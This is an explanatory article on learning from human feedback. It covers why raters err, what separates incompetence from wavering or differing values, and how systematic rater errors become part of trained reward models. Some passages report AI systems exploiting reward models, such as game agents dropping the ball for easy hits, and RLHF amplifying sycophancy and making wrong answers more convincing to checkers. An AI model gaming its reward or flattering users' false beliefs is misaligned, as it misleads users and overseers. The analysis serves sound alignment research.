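# Telling a rater's lack of competence from inconsistent preferences when learning from human feedback

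## How systems learn from comparisons, and how not knowing differs from wavering

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of an AI system's outputs to train it. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether an answer is helpful or pleasant to read. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, compares two outputs and picks one. Training then makes the system more likely to produce the kind of output that raters pick.

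Raters sometimes contradict themselves. The usual method treats these contradictions as random noise around one stable preference, with errors that don't favour any kind of output. But raters may contradict themselves because they cannot judge the outputs, or because they have no settled preference between them. The difference matters because better information helps raters who cannot judge, but may do nothing for those who have not decided what they want.

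### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The first step is to collect comparisons, in which the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a rater says which is better. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the main reason for asking this way is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The rater's choice is only relative, because the rater has to choose even when both answers are wrong.

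In the second step, developers use the picks to train a separate reward model. The model predicts an output's reward, an unobservable number that represents how much the rater values the output. Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that returns a single score. They then feed it both answers from each comparison and adjust it until the answers that raters picked tend to score higher. The penalty they minimise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual pick. A pick that the model gave a 73% chance adds about 0.31 to the penalty, and one that it gave a 27% chance adds about 1.31.

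In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Raters never see most of these new answers. If the reward model has learned a rater's mistake, training will make answers that reflect the mistake more likely.

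According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is right. Comparisons are still the main method for training models on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The formula that links reward to choice

To learn rewards from picks, developers need an assumption about how one leads to the other. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version that allows raters to differ, the chance that a rater picks output A over output B is

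P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, exp is the exponential function, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how closely choices follow reward. Suppose A's reward is one unit higher than B's. A rater with β = 0 guesses, picking A half the time. A rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it over 99% of the time. The simplest version of the formula leaves β out, which is the same as setting it to 1 for every rater.

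The chance that a rater picks the better output depends as much on the gap in value between the two outputs as on β. With β at 1, the rater picks the better output 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, consider this a strength of the formula, since people do make more mistakes when two options are close in value. They illustrate β with three imaginary professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50, who advise on which kinds of paper are worth reading. The kinds of paper have relevance scores of 8, 5 and 1. In choosing between the most and the least relevant kind, the professor with β of 0 guesses at random, the one with 0.01 is right about 51.7% of the time, and the one with 50 is almost never wrong.

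The formula uses only the product of β and the gap, so choices alone do not reveal β. If β is zero or more, the better output has at least an even chance of being chosen. The formula therefore cannot describe a rater who picks the worse output nine times out of ten, unless we conclude that the output we called worse was actually better.

### Competence, inconsistency and a running example

Ines, a hypothetical user, runs a small web shop and compares a chatbot's answers to her programming questions. She wants code that works and keeps her customers' data safe. One answer is twelve tidy lines that paste whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a malicious visitor can insert their own commands. The other is longer and clumsier but handles the visitor's text safely. Ines cannot see the flaw, so she picks the tidy code every time she faces this kind of choice.

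She also judges pairs of answers that contain the same code and differ only in tone. She picks the friendly answer on Monday but, given the same pair on Thursday, picks the formal one.

Competence is the ability to pick the output that one's own preferences would favour if one understood both outputs. Ines lacks it on the code, because she would have chosen the clumsy answer if she had understood the flaw. The standard is her own preference, so an expert who prefers a different programming style does not show that she lacks competence. Competence also varies with the subject. On tone, Ines can see everything that matters to her choice, and no expert could tell her which answer she should have liked.

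A rater is inconsistent if they judge the same or equivalent comparisons differently, or make judgements that cannot all fit one ranking. Ines is inconsistent about tone but perfectly consistent about code.

Real programmers resemble her when judging code. In the user study of *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 people with programming experience compared answers from that year's ChatGPT with answers written by human programmers. Although they could run the code and search the web, they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer about two-thirds of the time, but when they preferred ChatGPT's, it was wrong 77% of the time. Seven of the 12 said that clear, thorough, well-reasoned explanations had misled them. The sample is tiny, and the chatbot is long outdated.

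The difficulty has persisted since that chatbot. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. All but one had at some time accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The more often developers accepted code because it "looks right", the more often they reported such bugs (a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). The data are self-reported and don't establish a cause, but they are consistent with raters judging code by its appearance.

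### The four combinations

Competence and consistency can each be present or absent, which gives four cases.

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | Ines wants short answers, can see which one is shorter, and picks it every time. | Ines understands two sound answers that differ in tone, and picks a different one on different days. |
| **Not competent** | Ines picks the tidy code with the hidden flaw every time. | Ines compares two methods of storing passwords, understands neither, and guesses afresh each time. |

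A rater who lacks competence may contradict herself constantly or not at all. If she knows she can't judge the answers, she may guess, and her guesses will contradict one another. A rater with a stable misconception, such as the belief that tidy code is safe code, gives the same wrong answer every time. This error is systematic, so collecting more of her choices only repeats it.

Teachers face the same problem with multiple-choice tests. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measured how evenly a class spreads its wrong answers over the wrong options. An even spread suggests guessing, while a cluster on one option suggests a shared misconception. They tried this with two groups of physics students, of 48 and 206, on a standard test about force and motion. On seven questions that most students failed and where the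 wrong answers clustered, about 81% of the wrong answers in one group and 79% in the other matched a misconception documented in earlier research.

They then split each group by total score. In 13 of 14 comparisons, among students who got one of these questions wrong, the higher scorers were more likely to have chosen the documented misconception. A little knowledge may likewise move a rater from guessing to a misconception, which would make her choices look more consistent.

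The parallel with RLHF is imperfect because Diener and colleagues measured spread across a class, while inconsistency concerns one person. A comparison of two outputs also has only one wrong option, so it isn't informative that wrong picks cluster there. But they can also cluster on a feature. If Ines picked the tidier code in nearly all her mistakes, tidiness is probably the source of them.

Consistency alone is thus poor evidence of competence. *Empirical assessment of expertise*, a psychology paper, measures expertise with a ratio that combines two necessary characteristics of an expert, responding differently to different cases and treating similar cases alike. Ines would do well on that measure too, because she always tells tidy code from untidy code and treats all tidy code alike. The measure can't detect that she is responding to the wrong thing, because it doesn't compare her judgments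 with the right answers.

A competent rater may waver for reasons that do little harm. If she finds two answers almost equally good, the formula predicts that she will choose each about half the time, and either choice serves her nearly as well. This could explain Ines's wavering over tone. Or tone could matter a good deal to her and the tone she wants could change with her mood, in which case one that didn't suit her mood would annoy her. Both would produce an even split over many repetitions, as would plain guessing.

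### Kinds of inconsistency

The plainest kind of inconsistency is a different answer to the same question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They class this as a non-attitude, meaning that the annotator had no opinion and supplied a number because the task required one. Another annotator scored a chatbot's neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They class this as a constructed preference, one that the person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The reply can seem balanced or evasive. Because the scores vary in both cases, the researchers relied on their own reading of the content to choose the label. Ines's picks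 on tone look more like a constructed preference, because she sees merit in both friendliness and formality.

Cyclic rankings are another kind of inconsistency. Suppose Ines picks a friendly answer over a terse one, the terse one over a formal one, and the formal one over the friendly one. She has never changed her mind about any pair, yet no set of rewards fits her choices, because each answer would have to be worth more than itself. This can happen when she focuses on a different feature in each pair. It can also happen by chance. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs produces a cycle one time in four, so a single cycle is weak evidence of anything.

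Judgements can also depend on wording. Ghafouri and colleagues report that an annotator gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The requests were equivalent in content but differed in technical phrasing. Wording effects need not be random, since a phrase that sounds alarming to a rater may push her scores the same way whenever it appears. The cause of the difference is also uncertain, because a rater who did not understand the technical terms might have given the same two scores.

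The last kind appears over time, when people make plans that they later abandon. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. One way to produce this pattern is to divide each sum by one plus the delay in days. Today's $100 then counts in full, and tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. A month ahead, the $100 counts as about $3.23 and the $110 as about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait. When day 30 arrives, the person switches and takes the $100. Ines does something similar if she tells the chatbot to explain things so that she learns, and then picks finished code without explanations each time a deadline is near.

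She understands both outputs each time, and anyone who knew her deadlines could predict the switch. Evans and colleagues therefore distinguish this time inconsistency from false belief, in which a person chooses badly because of a mistaken view of the world. Ines's trust in tidy code is an example of false belief.

### When people simply want different things

Two raters may also disagree because of a value difference, meaning they understand the outputs equally well but want different things. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, six participants named language style as a reason for their preferences. Two liked the casual style of the human answers, and four liked the polite, well-structured style of ChatGPT's. None of them was making a mistake, and each may have been perfectly consistent.

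One way to separate the cases is to imagine that both raters come to understand everything relevant about the two outputs. If Ines and a security engineer disagree about the tidy code, the disagreement should disappear once she sees the flaw, since both want safe code, but a disagreement about tone will remain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the errors in preference data, and treats separately cases where several outputs are valid because users have different intentions. Freedman and colleagues assume in their model that all raters share the same values and differ only in how reliably they report them. They leave the question of how to combine conflicting values to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

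The raw rate of disagreement does little to show why raters disagree. Freedman and colleagues note that in three influential RLHF projects, annotators and researchers disagreed with one another 23% to 37% of the time. Mistakes, wavering and value differences could all have contributed to this. If half of a group always prefers friendly answers and half always prefers formal ones, their pooled choices split evenly, as Ines's do, even though no one in the group wavers.

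Some apparent differences in values arise because annotators interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each consistently reports a real preference, so repeating the comparison would not expose the misunderstanding, but asking them what they took the word to mean might.

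## What goes wrong when every error is treated as random noise

A rater's random errors do limited damage, and more data repairs much of it. But if she has misunderstood the outputs, the standard method builds her misunderstanding into the reward. Some arithmetic with Ines's two pieces of code shows how much the outcomes differ.

### Random mistakes shrink the reward gap

Suppose Ines learns to spot the flaw and would now choose the safe code over the tidy code 90% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model with β at 1, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of 9 to 1 give a gap of 2.20 in favour of the safe code.

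Now suppose a faulty button reverses one in five of her answers, whatever she is comparing. The safe code is recorded as the winner when she picks it and the button works (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or when she picks the tidy code and the button reverses her answer (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). It wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, which gives a fitted gap of 1.05. This is about half the gap without the faulty button, but it still favors the safe code, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

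Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. At this flip rate, a true gap of 0.20 comes out as 0.12, and one of 4.60 as 1.35. No gap can come out above 1.39, because even an answer that Ines would never reject loses a fifth of its comparisons. The reward model will underestimate how bad a disastrous answer is but still rank it last. A developer who knew the flip rate could recover the original 90% by subtracting 0.2 from 0.74 and dividing by 0.6.

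Reward models trained on real comparisons lose about as much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the labels on a random share of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers and trained two sizes of reward model on the result. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger. The models' accuracy at predicting which answer raters had preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. The noise also strengthened the correlation between the scores and the length of the answers, from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, which the arithmetic doesn't predict.

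### Systematic mistakes become part of the reward

Now suppose there is no faulty button, but the rater can't see the flaw and picks the tidy, flawed code 70% of the time. The fitted reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85, in favour of the flawed code. After 1,000 such choices, the standard error is about 0.07, so the 95% range runs from 0.71 to 0.98. After 10,000 choices, the standard error falls to about 0.02, so more data narrows the estimate around a gap that still favours the flawed code.

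Correcting for random noise makes a systematic error worse. Suppose a rater prefers the flawed code in 70% of comparisons. A developer who believes that a fifth of the labels are accidental flips will subtract 0.2 from 0.7, divide by 0.6, and conclude that the rater's true preference for the flawed code is 83%. The log-odds in favour of the flawed code rise from 0.85 to 1.61.

Training then makes the flaw more common. In an idealised version of the reinforcement learning step, training multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(k × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one, where k is larger when developers penalise drift from the starting model less. Suppose the starting model writes the flawed version 10% of the time, and the two versions differ in reward only by the 0.85. The trained model writes the flawed version 21% of the time if k is 1, and 88% of the time if k is 5. The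 flaw can also become more common without retraining. If the starting model writes 16 drafts and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, the chosen draft will contain the flaw 81% of the time, because a flawed draft wins whenever there is at least one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. Under light training, agreement becomes more common when the starting model's agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its correcting ones. If the reward model fits the raters' choices well, the agreeing answers earn more when raters favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition, because a few comparisons in which they overwhelmingly reject the agreeing answer can outweigh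 many in which they slightly prefer it.

To see how often this occurs, they took factual questions in which the user states a wrong belief, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of drafts made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others, so this kind of selection can amplify a rater's good judgement as well as a rater's mistakes.

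The experiment starts from reward models that are already trained, so it can't show why they score agreeing answers higher. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may share the user's misconception, or may recognise it and still find the agreeing answer kinder. Only the raters who share the misconception lack competence.

### How researchers simulate imperfect raters

Researchers seldom know what a real rater would have chosen with full understanding. Many therefore test their methods on scripted raters, whose true reward they set themselves. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, built 100 such raters for each of several tasks in which simulated robots walk or handle objects. The raters compare short clips of the robot's movement, and four numbers describe each one:

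- The temperature, which is the report's β, is 1, 5 or infinite. A rater with infinite β always follows the reward.
- Short-sightedness makes the rater discount the earlier part of a clip. At the strongest setting, a moment ten steps before the end counts about 11% as much as the last one.
- The flip rate, between 0% and 20%, is the chance that the rater's answer comes out reversed.
- The tie threshold sets how close two clips must be in reward for the rater to call them equal.

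These raters can be careless, hasty or vague, but all 100 compute their answers from the same true reward. None of them believes that a stumbling robot is walking well, and none wants anything different from the others. The flip rate is also the same however hard the comparison is. Only short-sightedness biases the answers in a consistent direction. Testing a method on these raters can show that it handles carelessness, but not how it would perform with someone like Ines.

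In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hired contractors to compare clips of a program playing video games. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. In simulations, error rates of that size made little difference in most of the nine games but did serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge. The reward model allowed for these errors by treating one answer in ten as random. It replaced each predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, so no answer ever had a predicted probability below 5%.

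The contractors' habits did harm that this allowance couldn't prevent. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the program hit the ball over clips in which it scored points, and the program learned to drop the ball sometimes to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although deaths don't affect the game's score, and the program became passive. The contractors could see what happened in each clip, but they seem to have been trying to coach the program and to have misjudged what it would learn.

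### Errors that depend on what the rater is looking at

A more realistic script would make errors more likely on some comparisons than on others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) wrote several such scripts and used them to test methods for learning from comparisons. The main tasks used three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a running robot called HalfCheetah, and a four-legged walker. In three additional tasks, a robot arm hammers, sweeps an object into a hole or presses a button. A scripted teacher judged pairs of clips correctly, and the researchers then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers.

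The choice of which answers to reverse varied. The table shows RIME's final score on HalfCheetah with 30% of labels wrong, where higher is better. RIME is a method designed to resist noise. It keeps labels that fit the reward model's current predictions and filters out or reverses those that conflict with them.

| Kind of noise | Where the wrong answers fall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Anywhere, at a fixed rate | 473 |
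| Magnitude | Pairs that differ greatly in how hard the robot's joints push | 440 |
| Similarity, raw | Pairs whose measurements are close | 381 |
| Similarity, compressed | Pairs that a neural network's summary places close together | 369 |
| Margin | Pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal scores | 182 |
| Hybrids | Pairs that combine margin with magnitude or similarity | 295 to 433 |
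| Adversarial | Pairs where the wrong answer best fits the model's predictions | 408 |

Each score is an average of five runs, which varied a good deal (standard deviations ran from 50 to 181). Many of the individual comparisons are therefore weak evidence, but overall it is fairly clear that feature-dependent noise did more harm than uniform noise. On the three walking and running robots, it gave the lower average score in 83% of comparisons when 10% of labels were wrong, and in 46%, 75% and 67% at the higher error rates. On the robot-arm tasks, it gave the lower score in all 15 comparisons at the 10% rate and in 53% to 87% at the other rates.

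Margin noise probably does so much harm because it affects the pairs where the predictions RIME relies on are least certain. At the 40% rate, the HalfCheetah agent scored 309 under uniform noise but learned practically nothing under margin noise, scoring 2.

Some patterns of error were easier to handle than uniform noise. With 40% of labels wrong, the button-pressing arm scored 2,907 under magnitude noise and 1,238 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues suspect that magnitude errors are easy to filter because they all share one feature, an unusual amount of force.

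They also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three methods with no protection against noise. By their count, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result is clearly bad. RIME did better still on the four-legged walker when judged by final scores, with the highest average in 23 of 32 settings, against 6 of 32 on HalfCheetah. SURF often did worst, perhaps because it uses its reward model to produce extra labels and so copies the teacher's errors. Resistance to random noise evidently carries over to some tasks but not others, and a developer can't tell in advance which kind of task they have.

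In another test, an AI model that reads images replaced the teacher and judged pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The smallest version of the model was wrong 46% of the time, yet the program that learned from it scored −201, where zero is best. When errors were made uniformly at random at the same rate, the program scored −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pictures in which the poles stood at nearly the same angle, where a wrong answer does little harm.

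Wu's experiments seem to point the other way. Swapping the 30% of pairs closest in score reversed 40% of the reward model's preferences on new pairs, while swapping the 30% furthest apart reversed only 23%. The results probably differ because Wu reversed every close pair, so whatever subtle quality separated those answers was reversed each time. That is a systematic error, whereas the image-reading model seems to have erred in both directions on near-ties. Two answers can also have similar reward model scores but differ greatly in value, as Ines's two pieces of code would if the model had never learned about the flaw.

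All the teachers in these studies are artificial. None of the scripted ones has a persistent preference for a particular feature, as Ines does for tidy code, so the results may understate how much harm a real misconception causes.

### What raters reward when they cannot or do not check

Evidence from people suggests that such tastes are common. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how one might arise when raters find an answer hard to evaluate, or are too tired or indifferent to try. They may fall back on the rule that longer is better, which the trained system then exploits. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them.

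In the largest recent test, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues' *Search Arena* (2025), 11,650 users in 136 countries put their own questions to pairs of chatbots that search the web, and cast about 12,000 votes. The researchers checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it in a sample of roughly 800 conversations. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win more votes, with a coefficient of 0.285 in a Bradley-Terry model, and irrelevant citations had nearly the same association, at 0.273. On the study's normalised scale, one unit more of either would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. The analysis is correlational, and users may have liked answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. But most users probably never opened the links. A difference in values is an unlikely explanation, because it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly want a citation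 that doesn't support the claim.

Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature behave differently from ordinary users. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its raters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and that length swayed them less than half as much as it swayed the users of *Search Arena*. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider mix of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. The questions and chatbots differed between the two projects, so the raters' knowledge can't explain all of the contrast, but it is what we would expect if ordinary users were judging citations by their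 presence.

Lack of effort, as well as lack of knowledge, can cause errors that aren't random. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer errors when rejecting a label meant they had to supply the right one, so their mistakes leaned towards approving the AI's suggestions. Offering bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference. This task had right answers and didn't involve comparing outputs, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that workload, breaks and time on task could shift preference labels in a similar way. That remains a hypothesis, partly because preference datasets rarely record these factors.

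### When averaging works

Treating errors as noise is reasonable when many people judge and the difference in quality is clear, because their errors cancel. If each of 11 raters independently picks the safe code 74% of the time, as in the example of the faulty button, the majority will be right about 96% of the time. This is consistent with Ibarz and colleagues' results, in which slips did little harm in most games.

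If each of the 11 instead picks the flawed code 70% of the time, the majority will choose it about 92% of the time. Voting can still correct a misconception if few people hold it. Suppose some raters always pick the tidy code and the rest pick the safe code 90% of the time. The pooled choices will favour the safe code as long as fewer than 44% of raters have the misconception. One person's systematic error then affects the pooled result much as random noise would. Pooling fails when most raters share the error, as many users of *Search Arena* apparently did with citations. It also fails when a chatbot learns from Ines alone, because nobody can outvote her.

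People repeat their judgements more reliably when the difference between two answers seems large. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "much better" were more consistent than "slightly better" ones, and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. That is a sensible way to filter out wavering, but it wouldn't catch Ines's error, because she might well call the tidy code much better both times.

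The usual procedure collects only one judgement per pair, as Wu notes. The reward model then averages judgements across similar pairs, which leaves in place any error those pairs share. Estimating a separate error rate for each rater or each kind of question relaxes the assumption that the rate is the same for all of them.

Some of the error in real data is the kind that a second opinion would fix. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked a widely used dataset, the same one that Wu later corrupted, against eight strong reward models. Over a quarter of the human labels agreed with at most three of the models. Three new annotators then examined a sample of 160 pairs. Of the labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a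 date asked for other activities, and the original rater preferred the answer that suggested board games again.

Majority voting would catch most slips like that. It would help less with the pairs on which the new annotators disagreed with one another. Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of those disagreements to mislabelling, and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for what counts as good enough. The reward models used in the audit had also learned from preference data, so if they had learned the same mistake as the raters, the audit would have counted the label as reliable.

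## What choices alone cannot reveal about their cause

A rater's choices contain limited information about why she makes errors or contradicts herself. In some cases, no number of further choices would help identify the cause.

### Careless raters and weak preferences

Choices depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, so a careful rater with a weak preference can have the same choice probabilities as a careless rater with a strong one. For example, a rater with a β of 4 who values A 0.5 units more than B picks A 88% of the time, and so does a rater with a β of 0.5 who values A 4 units more.

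Having a rater compare more outputs doesn't separate the size of their rewards from β, which measures how reliably they choose the output with the higher reward. Multiplying all the rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the model's prediction for every choice unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake is indistinguishable from an irrational player with a lot at stake.

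Developers get around this by fixing the scale. The usual way, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is to treat β as a single fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats reward as a weighted sum of features and requires the weights to add up to one. If the fitted coefficients are 3 for correctness and 1 for brevity, β is their sum, 4, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the value of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

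Each of these rules lets us compute β by assuming how much is at stake for the rater. Suppose Ines's coefficients add up to 4 and another user's add up to 1. The sum-to-one rule implies that Ines's β is four times as high, but she may instead care four times as much about both features. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that any claim about the right value of β is meaningless until someone sets the scale of the rewards.

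If we knew β, this problem would disappear. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves this for agents that act step by step and choose noisily in line with their reward. Given β, their behaviour determines the reward up to two kinds of change that don't affect behaviour. One adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it on leaving, and the other shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

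Confusing carelessness with weak preference does little harm when a developer trains a model on one rater's choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* points out that only the ratio between the scale of the rewards and the penalty for drifting from the starting model affects the result, so doubling both gives the same trained model. But the confusion matters when a system has to decide how to handle a near-even split. If Ines picks A 52% of the time, a second look could help her a great deal if she is being careless about something important to her, but would waste her time if she hardly cares.

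If β varies with the subject, we also lose the ability to compare gaps. With a single β for all of a rater's choices, log-odds of 2 on one pair and 1 on another mean that the first gap is twice as large. With a varying β, they might not. Ines is guessing about password storage, so her β is near zero on that subject, while an even split between two tones might mean that the gap is near zero. The formula gives roughly even odds in both cases.

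The answers also have to differ in enough ways. If the tidy code in a dataset were always also safe, we could not tell from Ines's choices which quality she was rewarding, however many she made.

### Three explanations for one majority

With many raters, further explanations become possible. Suppose each of a large group of raters chooses once between outputs X and Y, and 70% choose X. Here are three groups that would produce this result:

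| Group | Share choosing X | Two different raters agree | The same rater agrees with herself when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers, choosing X 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| 70% of raters always choose X and 30% always choose Y | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| 40% of raters always choose X and 60% guess | 70% | 58% | 70% |

A wavering rater picks X twice with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and Y twice with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so she repeats her answer 58% of the time. In the group with guessers, the firm 40% always repeat their answer and the other 60% do so half the time, so the group's average repeat rate is 70%.

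A developer who collects one choice from each rater sees the same data, including the same rate of disagreement between raters, whether the raters are wavering, firmly divided, or guessing. But the three groups need different treatment. Averaging suits raters who waver, while a firmly divided group may need two different models. Raters who guess may need more information, or someone else may need to judge in their place.

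Asking each rater twice separates these three groups, but other groups could produce the same results. If half the raters chose X 94.5% of the time and the other half chose it 45.5% of the time, the overall share would again be 70% and raters would again agree with themselves 70% of the time on average, even though none of them has a completely firm preference. Asking each rater several more times would reveal the difference.

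Even 100% agreement doesn't show whether the majority is right. Suppose 70% of raters prefer X to Y. If X is Ines's tidy but flawed code and Y is the safe code, the 70% may all share her misconception while the other 30% have spotted the flaw. If X is the safe code, the majority is right. If X and Y differ only in tone, the split may reflect different values, with nobody mistaken.

### What repeated questions and abstentions can identify

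Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how far each kind of data narrows down the explanation. They describe the responses to a single comparison with three quantities:

- The lean is the share of responses that prefer X minus the share that prefer Y. It is 0.4 for all three groups in the table.
- Persistent disagreement is how much raters differ from one another in their own average lean, measured as a variance. It is 0 for the waverers, 0.84 for the firmly divided group and 0.24 for the group with guessers.
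- The no-preference share is the proportion of responses in which the rater has no strict preference at that moment, and picks one only because the interface demands it. It is 0.6 for the group with guessers, if they guess for this reason, and 0 for the other two.

They then prove which quantities each kind of data can identify:

| Data | Lean | Persistent disagreement | No-preference share |
|---|---|---|---|
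| One forced choice per anonymous rater | Yes | No | No |
| Forced choices, with some raters asked twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| One choice per rater, with an option to abstain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeated questions and an option to abstain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When anonymous raters are forced to choose, a 70 to 30 split is compatible with any no-preference share from 0 to 0.6 and any persistent disagreement from 0 to 0.84, as long as their sum is at most 0.84. Adding raters only makes the estimate of the 70% more precise. If two explanations predict the same data, any test between them will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

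Asking raters the same question more than once reveals stable differences between them, because such differences make two raters disagree more often than one rater disagrees with herself. The gap between those two rates is exactly half the persistent disagreement. In the group with guessers, two different raters disagree 42% of the time and a single rater disagrees with herself 30% of the time, so the gap is 0.12 and the persistent disagreement is 0.24.

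Asking the same question repeatedly can't distinguish a rater who is torn from one who has no preference and picks at random. Suppose a rater named Ines splits evenly on tone because her preference really changes, and on password storage because she has no idea. Her repeated answers would look the same in both cases. An option to abstain would separate the two cases if she used it for password storage but not for tone.

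These results rest on assumptions that real raters may not meet. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater's two answers are independent once we know her stable tendencies. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, her wavering will look like a firm preference. They assume that raters abstain when they have no strict preference, though some may guess to avoid seeming ignorant. They also assume that a rater without a preference chooses each output half the time.

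Choices can mislead us about preferences if raters who have no preference don't guess fairly. Suppose 70% of raters have no preference and always click on the longer answer, X, while the other 30% firmly prefer Y. X wins by 70 to 30, although everyone who has a preference prefers Y. Every rater would also give the same answer if asked again, so we couldn't distinguish this group from one in which 70% firmly prefer X. Saravanan and colleagues show that without knowing how raters guess, we can't identify even which way their preferences lean from forced choices. In *Search Arena*, some users rewarded irrelevant citations, which suggests that this kind of guessing is a real risk.

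Under these assumptions, the quantities can be estimated. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested a rule for choosing between averaging out noise, personalising the model and asking for richer feedback. With 512 forced choices per question alone, the rule performed near chance. It reliably chose the right response in all three situations only when they added both repeated questions and abstentions, up to 64 of each. Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data, while most preference datasets have only one choice per question. For one question, with both quantities at least 0.1 from the thresholds that decide the response and a 5% risk of error, the guarantee requires about 61,000 single choices and 15,000 repeated pairs.

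None of the three quantities measures competence. Saravanan and colleagues warn that persistent disagreement may reflect different values, or merely different scoring standards or readings of the task. A stable misconception would also produce persistent disagreement. The no-preference share combines ties with comparisons that a rater finds impossible to make, although separate buttons would distinguish the two. Ines would press neither button when she sees the tidy code, because she is sure of her answer.

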